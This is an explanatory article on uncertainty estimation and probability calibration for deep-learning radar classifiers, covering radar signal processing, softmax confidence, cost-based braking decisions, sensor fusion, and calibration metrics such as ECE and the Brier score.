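# Uncertainty estimation for deep-learning radar classifiers

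## What does a radar classifier receive, and what does it report?

Uncertainty estimation for radar classifiers is the study of how likely a neural network is to be right when it identifies an object from a radar echo. A radar transmits radio waves and records what comes back. A classifier takes this recording and picks one class from a fixed list, such as car, bicycle or pedestrian. In current research the classifier is usually a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers that are set by training on labelled examples. The network also outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class, and the largest is called the confidence. Engineers would like to treat the confidence as a probability, so that about nine in ten answers given at 0.9 are right. Often they cannot, partly because of the radio measurement and partly because of the network's final calculation.

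### From echo to spectrum

Cars mostly use frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar, which typically operates between 76 and 81 GHz according to *SSRaDNet* (2026), an empirical study of radar object detection. The radar transmits a chirp, a short signal whose frequency rises at a steady rate. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency. The receiver mixes the echo with the signal being transmitted and keeps the difference between their frequencies, called the beat frequency. Echoes from farther objects arrive later, so their beat frequencies are higher. If the chirp rises by S hertz per second, an object at distance r produces a beat frequency of 2Sr/c, where c is the speed of light.

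A radar needs more than one chirp to measure speed. Between chirps, a moving object shifts too little to change the beat frequency noticeably, but enough to change the wave's phase, the point in its cycle at which it arrives. *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the speed as v = λΔφ/(4πT), where λ is the wavelength, Δφ is the change in phase and T is the time between chirps. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so an object that moves one millimetre closer changes the phase by about half a cycle. This method measures only speed along the radar's line of sight, so an object crossing at a right angle registers almost no speed.

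A radar finds direction by comparing the signals at different antennas. A wave from the side reaches one antenna slightly before its neighbour, and the phase difference between them, 2πd sin θ/λ for antennas a distance d apart, gives the angle θ. Several transmitters and several receivers act like a larger "virtual" array with one channel per transmitter-receiver pair.

A Fourier transform computes how strong each frequency is in a series of samples. Distance, speed and direction all appear as frequencies or steady changes of phase, so the same transform works for all three. Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, describe the widely used method of arranging the samples in a block whose three sides are time within the chirp, chirp number and antenna, and transforming along each side. Each cell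 of the result holds the received power for one distance, speed and direction. This transformed block, or a flat slice of it, is the radar spectrum.

How much detail the radar data contains depends on the hardware. *Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Automotive Radar Spectra* (Patel, Rambach and colleagues, 2019) used a 77 GHz radar with a bandwidth of 1 GHz, a measurement time of 15 ms, and 4 transmitting and 4 receiving antennas, which give 16 virtual channels. *SpINR* (2025) derives the smallest separation in distance that an FMCW radar can resolve as c/2B, which depends only on the bandwidth B. For this radar, it is 15 cm, and the corresponding step in speed is about 0.13 m/s. Resolution in direction is much coarser. Sixteen channels at half-wavelength spacing resolve roughly 2/16 of a radian, or 7 degrees, which is nearly 4 m at a distance of 30 m. A car 4.5 m long can therefore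 spread over about thirty distance cells at that distance and still fit within a single resolvable step in angle.

### From spectrum to class

A full spectrum covers the whole scene, but the classifier takes one object at a time. Patel and colleagues first ran a detector over the map of distance and speed to mark cells that stood out from the level of those around them. They then cut out a block of 5 m in distance, 0.7 m/s in speed and 0.5 radian in angle around each object's strongest peak, and kept only the speed slice with the highest intensity. This left an image of 64 distance cells by 66 angle cells. Half a radian is only about four times the smallest angle the array can resolve, so the 66 angle cells hold much less independent detail than 66 separate measurements would.

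The picture then went into a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image and so responds to a pattern wherever it occurs. The network had three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 128 filters, followed by two ordinary layers of 512 and 32 units before the output. After each convolutional layer, a step that averaged neighbouring cells halved the picture's height and width. The task was to distinguish seven stationary objects on a test track: a car, a construction barrier, a motorbike, a baby carriage, a bicycle, a garbage container and a stop sign.

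The network's accuracy on single measurements was 59.7%, averaged over the classes. Part of the error came from the cut-out, which spans half a radian, or about 15 m at a range of 30 m, and so can include reflections from neighbouring objects. Fading out everything more than 2.5 m from the centre raised accuracy to 65.3%. A majority vote over successive measurements helped more, with a reported gain of 18% from one second of data. Voting works because an echo depends so strongly on the angle from which the radar sees the object that the predicted class can change between consecutive measurements, 57 ms apart. Any confidence attached to a single measurement is unstable for the same reason.

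Zhou and colleagues note that commercial radars output only point clouds, which are lists of detections with distance, angle and speed. Viktor (2026) warns in *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of vehicle sensors, that the filtering used to produce these lists may remove information that is still in the underlying signal. Patel's team worked on spectra for this reason, but doing the same requires access to an earlier stage of the sensor's processing, which commercial products usually don't provide.

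### Weak echoes, and labels that nobody can check by eye

The wave spreads out on its way to the object, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Each trip costs a factor of distance squared, so the received power falls with the fourth power of distance. The radar equation puts it as

P_received = P_transmitted · G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴),

where G is the antenna gain, R the distance and σ the radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how strongly the object reflects towards the radar. A stop sign at 35 m returns about 1/150 of the power that it returns at 10 m, while the noise of the receiver stays where it was.

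An object with a small radar cross-section can also return as much power as a more distant object with a larger one. Zhou and colleagues cite average cross-sections of 2 to 3 dBsm (a little under 2 square metres) for pedestrians and bicycles and 10 dBsm (10 square metres) for normal cars. With those values, a pedestrian at about 52 m returns as much power as a car at 80 m. The comparison is rough because cross-section varies widely with viewing angle and material, but it shows why signal strength alone cannot identify an object.

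A person looking at the spectrum has much the same difficulty as the network. The resolution is fine in depth but coarse from side to side. Many surfaces act as mirrors at these wavelengths and reflect most of the wave away from the radar, so the image shows a few bright spots where a photograph would show an outline. In *RADIATE* (2020), a dataset of radar images recorded in bad weather, annotators checked the matching camera image before drawing each box because people found it hard to recognise objects in the radar images. *Automated Ground Truth Estimation of Vulnerable Road Users in Automotive Radar Data* (2019) reports that even trained experts need several hours to label the radar detections from a few seconds of a complex scene by hand. Labels based on camera images can also be misplaced. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a 50 ms time difference between the two sensors shifts the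 label by a metre if the other vehicle moves at 20 m/s relative to the radar.

Patel and colleagues assigned labels automatically rather than by eye, using satellite positioning to locate every object and the test vehicle. These labels reliably record which object was at each position, but not whether its echo was good enough to identify it. A stop sign at 10 m and the same sign at 35 m therefore both enter the training set labelled with complete certainty.

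### Other radar inputs

Micro-Doppler signatures come from parts that move differently from the body they belong to. A part approaching at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. The shift is about 1 kHz for a hand moving at 2 m/s towards a 77 GHz radar, so swinging limbs or turning rotors add bands beside the main shift. A Fourier transform over successive short windows turns the echo into a spectrogram, an image of frequency shift against time. Researchers use spectrograms to recognise human activities and types of drone, as *Cross-Attention Transformer for Coherent Detection in Radar Under Low-SNR Conditions* describes, and to tell small drones from birds, as in *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive*.

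Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) flies on an aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes received along its path, as if it had one very long antenna. This gives it fine detail across the line of sight, which a car's radar lacks. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists ships, aircraft and ground vehicles as the usual targets, sometimes identified down to the model, such as a Boeing 737 or an Airbus A330. The processing resembles the automotive chain. A quick pass finds candidate regions, a closer one removes natural clutter, and a classifier labels the remaining regions. SAR images look more like photographs than automotive spectra do, but speckle (a grainy interference pattern) and geometric distortion make them hard to interpret by eye too.

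A range profile is a one-dimensional signal that records the strength of the echo from each slice of distance along the target, with peaks where something reflects well. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) explains that long-range radars, which scan large areas quickly, often reduce the echo to this form to save computation. Range profiles are used to recognise ships and aircraft. For example, Bi, Xu and colleagues (2025) used both simulated and measured profiles of aircraft in *Teaching large language models to see in radar*. Because each profile contains so little information, the viewing angle matters a great deal. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026), a study of ships, cites earlier work in which a change of one degree altered the signal significantly.

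### Logits and softmax

Whatever the input, the usual classifier ends in the same step. The last layer produces one raw score per class, a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

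A network with three classes, car, bicycle and stop sign, might produce logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, which add up to 63.0. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives 0.87 for car, 0.12 for bicycle and 0.02 for stop sign (these add up to 1.01 because of rounding). The network classifies the object as a car, with a confidence of 0.87.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −8 and −10 give the same three probabilities as 4, 2 and 0, although every raw score is ten lower. If low scores for every class indicated that the input resembled nothing in the training set, softmax would discard that information. Doubling the original logits to 8, 4 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.87 to 0.98 without changing the ranking. The formula does not ensure that predictions with a confidence of 0.87 are right 87 times in 100. Patel,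 Beluch and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, call this value a "pseudo-confidence" and found it too high in practice.

Because the outputs sum to one, all the probability goes to classes on the list. If the three-class radar is pointed at a wooden pallet, the network will still divide all the probability among car, bicycle and stop sign. The closest it can come to "none of these" is an even split, which is a third each with three classes or 0.14 each with seven. Patel and colleagues name the even split as the ideal output for an unknown object, and low confidence in the most similar class as the next best. But an even split is also the right output for a familiar object whose echo is too poor to classify, so the output would not distinguish the two cases. Adding an "other" class would help only to the extent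 that its training examples resembled the unknown objects encountered later.

Such objects do appear, because a detector marks anything that stands out from its surroundings. Patel and colleagues' 2019 system classified only detections that had a label, and they acknowledged that it could not yet handle others, such as a kerb or a false detection.

### Ambiguous echoes and unfamiliar objects

A confidence of 0.4 can have several causes, and what an engineer should do about it depends on the cause.

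Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from ambiguity in the measurement itself, so adding training data does not remove it. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, show a stop sign at 35 m whose spectrum contains one small peak close to the noise floor. A pedestrian or a car at 80 m can produce much the same peak. More recordings of distant stop signs would only help the network estimate how often such a peak belongs to a stop sign. Driving closer would help because it gives the radar a different measurement.

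Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited training data and shrinks as the data grow. Suppose the training set contains saloons and hatchbacks but no pickup trucks. A pickup at 10 m may return a strong, detailed and unambiguous echo, but the training examples don't determine which side of the network's decision boundaries it will fall on. Adding a few hundred recordings of pickups would probably resolve this uncertainty. Softmax gives a single set of probabilities that combines both kinds of uncertainty, and some methods built on it use formulas to try to separate them.

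Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a classifier is trained and those in which it is used. In radar, the standard example is a new street. In the *Investigation* study, Patel and colleagues recorded two scenes with the same seven classes, so every object in the second scene still had a correct label available. For the second scene, they moved the objects, drove past them in different patterns and used different models of car, bicycle and motorbike. A network trained on the first scene correctly classified 81.7% of new recordings from that scene and 59.4% of those from the second. Because several things changed at once, the 22-point drop cannot be attributed to any one of them.

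An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, in the narrow sense, is an object of a class that was absent from training, so none of the classifier's possible answers is correct. The same team collected spectra of five such objects, including sandbags and concrete blocks. Some researchers also call a known object in unfamiliar conditions out-of-distribution, which matters when comparing their results. A single echo can also have more than one of these problems. A distant sandbag may produce only a single weak peak, just as the stop sign does, and nothing in the spectrum then shows that the object is unfamiliar.

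## Why does it matter whether the reported probability is right?

When a radar classifier reports "pedestrian, 0.05", the car's software must decide whether to brake or drive on. The better choice depends on the probability and on how harmful each mistake would be. If the reported probability is wrong by a factor of ten, the software can make the wrong choice even if the classifier ranked the classes correctly.

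### When to brake for an unlikely pedestrian

Suppose the radar detects something ahead, and p is the probability that it is a pedestrian. Braking for a harmless object costs C_false, which includes the risk that the car behind runs into this one. Driving on when the object is a pedestrian costs C_miss. In this simple version correct decisions cost nothing. A car that brakes pays C_false with probability 1 − p, and a car that drives on pays C_miss with probability p. Braking therefore has the lower expected cost when

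(1 − p) · C_false < p · C_miss,

and solving for p gives the rule

brake when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general decision threshold, which allows for correct decisions that have costs too. Elkan points out that it can be best to act as if one class were true even when another is more probable. If a miss is 100 times as costly as a false stop, and correct decisions have no cost, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/101, or about 0.01. It should therefore brake for an object that is 98% likely to be harmless.

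The figure of 100 is an illustration. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) uses 10 as an example, which would put the threshold at 0.09. Real braking systems may use a much higher threshold. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), automatic emergency braking is so abrupt that a false stop is dangerous, so engineers tune it for extremely few false stops and accept more misses. False stops are also worse at high speed. The right threshold therefore changes with the car's speed and the traffic behind it, and the classifier must supply a p that works with whichever threshold applies.

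Suppose a classifier reports a 0.005 probability of a pedestrian when the true probability is 0.05, and that a false stop counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 100. The car drives on because the reported value is below the braking threshold of about 0.01. The expected loss from driving on is 0.05 × 100 = 5, while the expected loss from braking is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. In a thousand such encounters, the car would fail to brake for about 50 pedestrians.

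*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this kind of loss. Among all cases with the same reported probability, c is the share that really are pedestrians, and t is the decision threshold. If the reported probability and c fall on opposite sides of t, the avoidable loss per case is (C_false + C_miss) · |c − t|. Here that is 101 × (0.05 − 0.0099) = 4.05, the difference between the expected loss of 5 for not braking and 0.95 for braking. If they fall on the same side, the avoidable loss is zero. For this object, a reported probability of 0.6 would be further from the truth than 0.005, but the car would correctly brake.

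With a threshold this low, the dangerous error is overconfidence that the object is not a pedestrian. In a two-class network, multiplying both logits by 1.8 is enough to reduce a pedestrian probability from 0.05 to 0.005. The top class stays the same, so an accuracy test would not detect the change.

A probability that is right for the training data can also be wrong on the road. Suppose half the training objects were pedestrians, but only one in ten objects on the road is a pedestrian. Elkan shows how to correct for this, provided that the radar measurements within each class are distributed the same way in both settings. His correction amounts to multiplying the odds, p/(1 − p), by the ratio of the new class odds to the old, which is 1/9 here. A reported 0.05 becomes 0.006, so the car should drive on after all. The corrected probability is right only if 0.05 was right for the training mix.

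### Declining to decide

A car or an operator can often decline to choose a class, for example by slowing gently while another sensor checks. Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), covers this case by assigning a loss to rejection. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) states the rule for any set of losses: the classifier calculates the expected loss of each possible answer and rejects if the smallest is greater than the loss for rejection.

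If every error carries a penalty of 1 and correct answers carry none, the top class is the answer with the lowest expected penalty, which is 1 minus the confidence. If rejecting a case carries a penalty of 0.1, the classifier should reject whenever its confidence is below 0.9. The three-class network described earlier reported "car" at 0.87, so it would reject the case. With its logits doubled, it reported 0.98 for the same echo and would have answered "car".

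For the pedestrian, suppose that slowing gently costs 0.3. Driving on costs 100p and braking costs 1 − p, so Chow's rule divides the range into three parts:

| Probability of a pedestrian | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| below 0.003 | drive on |
| 0.003 to 0.7 | slow gently and look again |
| above 0.7 | brake hard |

The middle option gives some protection against a wrong probability. A report of 0.005 falls in the middle band, so the car incurs a loss of 0.3 instead of 5. But the car would still drive straight on if the report were 0.002. The fixed loss of 0.3 also makes the middle option look better than it is, because waiting leads to a greater loss when the object is a pedestrian.

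*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the class probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports an advantage on remote-sensing images from several sensors. Separate thresholds can compensate for a network that is overconfident about one class, but setting them requires labelled data.

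### When the radar and the camera disagree

A car may use a reported probability in another calculation before acting on it. Many systems combine several sensors, and Bayes' rule gives a simple way to do so. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) derives the formula for ordinary and thermal cameras. For each class, the formula multiplies the probabilities from the two sensors and divides by the class's prior probability (how likely the class is before any measurement), then rescales the results to sum to one. It is exact if the two measurements are independent once the true class is known.

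Take equal priors, so that the division makes no difference. The radar classifier gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.99, while the camera classifier gives "no pedestrian" 0.95 and so leaves 0.05 for a pedestrian. The products are

- pedestrian: 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495
- no pedestrian: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095

and the fused probability of a pedestrian is 0.0495/0.0590, or about 0.84. Suppose, though, that the radar classifier is overconfident, and objects to which it gives 0.99 are pedestrians only 85% of the time. With 0.85 in place of 0.99 the products are 0.0425 and 0.1425, and the fused probability is about 0.23.

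The swing is so large because fusion combines odds. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, and 0.85 means odds of 5.7 to 1, so the error of 0.14 makes the radar's odds about 17 times too high. The camera's odds of 19 to 1 the other way would have outweighed the radar's correct odds, but they don't outweigh 99 to 1.

Whether this changes what the car does depends again on the losses assigned to each outcome. With a threshold of 0.01, the car brakes in both cases. A system that takes the more probable class would switch from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian", and one that follows the table above would switch from hard braking to gentle slowing. The reverse case, in which an overconfident radar output outweighs a justified camera warning, is more worrying. Suppose the camera gives a pedestrian probability of 0.8 and the radar gives only 0.001. The fused probability is 0.004, and under the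 simple two-action rule the car drives on. If the radar's calibrated probability was 0.1, the fused probability should have been 0.31, and driving on has an expected loss of 31, compared with 0.69 for braking.

For this reason, some designs correct the detectors' scores before combining them. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), which uses lidar and camera data to find pedestrians, puts a calibration layer between the detectors and the fusion step to turn raw detection scores into probabilities.

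Even after each sensor is corrected separately, the fused probability can be wrong, because the formula assumes the sensors are independent and they may not be. Two sensors that each give a pedestrian 0.9 produce a fused probability of 0.99. If they tend to be wrong about the same objects, such as people half hidden behind a parked van, the second sensor adds little information and the correct probability stays closer to 0.9. Successive measurements from one radar raise the same problem. Combining ten readings of 0.7 gives 0.9998, although readings taken a fraction of a second apart may all come from one misleading reflection. Chen and colleagues found that their formula worked well even where independence did not hold, with a relative improvement of more than 13% over earlier methods on two benchmarks. However, that improvement was in detecting objects, and it does not show that a fused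 0.9 is right nine times in ten.

### Radar networks that add sensors until they are sure enough

Svenningsson, Kruse and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Cognitive Classification Systems for Radar Networks for Increased Reliability*, tested what happens when a radar system makes decisions with overconfident probabilities. Their system had to tell two classes apart using the fewest sensors whose expected confidence reached a goal set by the user. The user gets that level of accuracy if the confidence is right, but if the confidence is too high, the system uses too few sensors to reach it.

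The classifier treated every feature of every measurement as independent and normally distributed. In the simulation, each of 50 available sensors measured two features, and the researchers could vary the correlation between the sensors' errors. A single sensor was right about 64% of the time, and the goal was 75%. The system met the goal when the errors were uncorrelated. Four sensors are enough in that case, with an accuracy of 76% calculated from the simulation's settings. When the correlation is 0.3, the same four sensors are right only about 70% of the time, because shared errors do not average out.

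The uncorrected classifier could not detect this, so as the correlation rose, it kept using few sensors and its accuracy fell further below the goal. Svenningsson and colleagues then corrected the probabilities with two standard methods that use labelled examples to estimate how often predictions with a given reported probability are correct.

Logistic calibration, or Platt scaling, passes the classifier's score s through an S-shaped curve,

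m(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·s + B)),

and chooses A and B to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With only two numbers to learn, it needs little data, but it works well only if the error has roughly the shape that the curve can undo.

Isotonic calibration maps scores to probabilities without assuming a fixed shape for the curve. It requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability, and it fits a step function to the data by least squares. Suppose equal numbers of objects scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 50%, 65% and 55% of them, respectively, belonged to the class. The drop from 65% to 55% breaks the requirement, so the method pools those two groups and gives both a probability of 60%.

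With either correction, the simulated system added sensors as the correlation increased and kept its accuracy at the goal, until it was using all 50 sensors at a correlation of about 0.3. Above that, accuracy fell, but expected confidence fell with it, so the user could still see that the goal was out of reach. In a second simulation, the two features within each sensor were also correlated, and the uncorrected classifier missed the goal even when the sensors were independent of each other.

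The researchers repeated the test with real measurements. Five ultra-wideband radars in a semicircle 6.38 m across recorded a person who was either walking or stationary. The team cut the spectrograms into one-second segments and reduced each to 20 features. The uncorrected classifier was more overconfident than in the simulation, perhaps because the features were strongly correlated. After correction, accuracy was almost always above the goal until the system had no more radars to add. Isotonic calibration came closest to the ideal, while logistic calibration helped mainly at confidences between 0.8 and 1.

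Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) give a likely reason for the difference in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of these methods. In their synthetic test, applying the logistic curve directly to probabilities did little for an overconfident classifier, because the curve's shape tends to push values away from the middle. Converting the probabilities to log-odds first avoids part of the problem. Isotonic calibration has a different weakness, since its lowest and highest steps can be exactly 0 and 1. If the pedestrian probability is 0, the car never brakes, and the 0 cancels whatever the other sensors report in the fusion formula. Engineers usually replace the 0 with a small positive number, which needs as much care as any other probability near the threshold.

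Svenningsson's classifier was a simple statistical model, not a deep network, so the study supports only the argument about decisions. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, had already found that models which wrongly assume independence push probabilities towards 0 and 1, and that the neural networks of the time did not. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that modern networks do tend to be overconfident, but Svenningsson's study cannot show by how much, because it used a different kind of classifier, with five radars and a walking person.

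### When ranking is enough

There is a good case that calibration is often unnecessary. A system that uses only the top class gives the same answer whether the network reports a probability of 0.6 or 0.99, so it only needs the network to rank the correct class first. For example, the majority vote that Patel and colleagues used in 2019 counts predicted classes and ignores their confidence.

The argument also applies to braking. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold works as well as correcting the probabilities if the true frequency never falls as the reported value rises. In the example with the reported 0.005, engineers could leave the classifier alone and set the car to brake at 0.001. Elkan recommends using data to find the threshold for classifiers that rank cases well but report extreme probabilities. Franc and colleagues show that rejection also needs only a correct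 ordering of cases by risk, if the designer tunes the cut-off to a target error rate or a target share of answered cases.

In practice, designers often choose a threshold by testing several values. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system in which a camera check confirms or dismisses radar detections. The system's designers tried six thresholds and chose 0.025, which confirmed 99.4% of real obstacles. They did not calculate the threshold from a probability and how serious each kind of error would be.

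The approach works as long as the decision, the harm from each kind of error and the conditions stay the same as when the designers chose the threshold, and nothing else uses the score. In the braking test, 77% of the obstacles that the system confirmed in controlled daytime recordings were real, compared with 27% in the evening, when street lighting and reflective surfaces produced extra edges in the image. The system still confirmed every real obstacle in the evening, so whether the same threshold was acceptable depends on how harmful a false stop is. A new threshold is also needed when the harm from an error changes, as it does whenever a car speeds up or another vehicle closes in behind. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, the main advantage of calibration is that one correction works for every threshold. Calibration also takes no more work than finding the right threshold, which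 Perez-Lebel and colleagues note requires the same comparison of reported and observed frequencies. Both methods learn from past data, so a change of conditions can make either unreliable.

Ranking objects correctly is not enough when fusion multiplies the radar score by other probabilities. Radar scores of 0.99 and 0.85 may give an object the same rank, but they affect the product very differently, and no threshold on the radar score alone can correct the fused result.

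Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, object more broadly that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful classifier. A somewhat miscalibrated system may still lead to good decisions, while a perfectly calibrated one can be useless. Suppose that 2% of all detected objects are pedestrians, and a classifier reports a pedestrian probability of 0.02 for every object, regardless of its radar echo. This classifier is perfectly calibrated, but a car that brakes whenever the reported probability exceeds 0.01 would brake for every object.

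*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the cost threshold is the best possible rule when the car has only a calibrated score to go on. But a score can be right on average for a group that mixes very different cases. If a thousand objects all receive 0.008 and eight of them are pedestrians, the score is calibrated, but it is below the threshold, so the car drives on every time. Yet 900 of the objects might be close, with a true chance of 0.001 each, and the other 100 distant and faint, with a true chance of 0.071. For each distant object, driving on would then have an expected cost of 7.1, compared with 0.93 for braking. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this kind of error grouping loss, and no correction based only on the score can remove it. The classifier, or whatever adjusts its output, would have to use the object's distance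 or the strength of its echo.

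## How is an uncertainty estimate tested?

Calibration alone does not make a classifier's probabilities useful, as the earlier example of a constant 0.02 for every object showed. An engineer has to test whether the reported probabilities match observed frequencies, whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, and whether objects of untrained classes stand out from familiar ones. A network can have one of these properties and lack the others. There are also many competing measures. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 major metrics for calibration alone.

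### Comparing probabilities with frequencies

A single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot test a confidence of 0.8. Testers therefore collect many labelled predictions, group them by similar confidence, and compare each group's mean confidence with its accuracy (the share of its predictions that were right). A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence, with one point per group. Calibrated groups lie on the diagonal, overconfident groups below it, and underconfident groups above it.

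Suppose a radar classifier makes 1,000 predictions. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 85% of those are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.60, and 55% of those are right. The two points lie 0.10 and 0.05 below the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

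where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Here the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Whether 0.08 is acceptable is a matter of judgement. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) found no precise criterion in the literature and chose to call anything below 0.10 acceptable for less critical tasks. The example would meet that criterion, although the answers it gives with 0.95 confidence are wrong 15% of the time instead of 5%.

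Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE treats a gap the same way at every confidence. A gap of 0.05 at a confidence of 0.55 means 11% more errors than the classifier reported, while the same gap at 0.95 means twice as many. Their alternative, the calibrated size ratio, divides each error by the error probability that the classifier reported:

CSR = (1/N) · Σ_wrong 1 / (1 − confidence).

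The ratio's expected value is 1 for a calibrated classifier. In the example, each of the 90 errors at 0.95 counts 20 and each of the 180 errors at 0.60 counts 2.5, so the ratio is 2.25. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that ECE can be below 1/N while this ratio is arbitrarily large, because a single error at a confidence close enough to 1 can make the ratio that large. This sensitivity is a drawback when labels are unreliable, since one mislabelled object with a confidence of 0.9999 would add 10 to the ratio in a test of 1,000 objects.

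### Choosing the groups, and collecting enough data

Real confidences usually take many values, so the tester has to decide where to divide them into groups. Equal-width grouping divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, usually 10 to 20. Deep networks tend to give most predictions a high confidence, so the top interval may hold nearly all the data while others are almost empty. Equal-count grouping sorts the predictions by confidence and divides the list into groups with the same number of predictions. Patel and colleagues used equal-count groups in their *Investigation* study of radar spectra.

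With either scheme, opposite errors can cancel inside a group. Suppose half the predictions in a group have a confidence of 0.92 and are right 97% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 93% of the time. The mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the group adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower groups would reveal these errors, but each would contain fewer predictions, making its accuracy estimate noisier.

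Noise raises the ECE because the formula takes absolute values, so chance departures in either direction add to the total. A perfectly calibrated classifier might make 200 predictions, all with a confidence close to 0.8, which the tester splits into ten groups of 20. On average 16 predictions in each group will be right, but a particular group may have 14 or 18 right. The expected ECE is about 0.07, although the true calibration error is zero. With 20,000 predictions in ten groups, it falls to about 0.007. ECE values from test sets of very different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

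*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by simulating predictions with a known calibration error, using confidence distributions fitted to real image classifiers. Equal-count groups consistently gave less bias than equal-width ones. In a further simulation, detecting a calibration error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 predictions, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 0.10 were reliably detectable. Roelofs and colleagues suggest increasing the number of equal-count groups for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each group to the next. They also tested whether the choice of estimator affects which correction method is selected for ten image classifiers. Their rule led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for seven of the classifiers, while standard ECE did so for three.

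These figures are for independent predictions, so a radar test may need even more data. Patel and colleagues point out that spectra recorded milliseconds apart in a static scene are almost identical. A thousand spectra from one drive past a parked bicycle contain far less information than one spectrum from each of a thousand bicycles, so error bars based on the number of spectra are too narrow.

### A perfect score for a useless classifier

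A network can have an ECE of zero even if it ignores the radar echo. On a test set with equal numbers of seven classes, a network that always assigns a probability of 1/7 to each class is right one time in seven, whichever class it picks. Its confidence therefore equals its accuracy, even though its output is the same for a car, a stop sign and an empty patch of road. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating groups of networks, describes the general case, where a classifier gives each class's share of the data as its probability for every input.

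Adjusting a trained network can also produce such a result. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that trivial adjustments can appear to be state of the art if a paper reports only calibration metrics. According to *Calibration in One Go* (2026), one of these adjustments replaces every confidence with the mean confidence.

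Strictly proper scoring rules close this loophole. A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty based on the reported probabilities and the true class. It is strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities, and nothing else, gives the lowest expected penalty. The two usual examples are

Brier score = mean of Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²,

negative log-likelihood = mean of −ln p_true,

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and p_true is the probability the network gave to the true class. Some authors, including Lane, also divide by the number of classes.

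A yes-or-no event shows why the Brier score penalises a constant answer. If the event has a true frequency q and the classifier reports p, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² penalizes a wrong probability. The term q(1 − q) remains even when p is exactly right, and it is small when q is close to 0 or 1. A classifier that separates the objects it nearly always gets right from those it often gets wrong therefore scores better than one that mixes them.

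The table applies this to the 1,000 predictions above, taking "the predicted class is right" as the event. Overall, 730 of them are right.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.60 (original) | 0.08 | 0.183 | 0.573 |
| 0.85 and 0.55 (corrected) | 0 | 0.176 | 0.529 |
| 0.73 for every prediction | 0 | 0.197 | 0.583 |

ECE does not distinguish the corrected classifier from the constant answer and ranks both above the original, while the two proper scores rank the constant answer last, below the overconfident original.

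Their drawback is that they combine calibration and the ability to separate cases in one number. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.007 of the original Brier score of 0.183, so a small gain in accuracy could hide a serious loss of calibration. Rankings by different metrics can also conflict. In the *JUCAL* experiments, a method that came second overall was among the worst by ECE.

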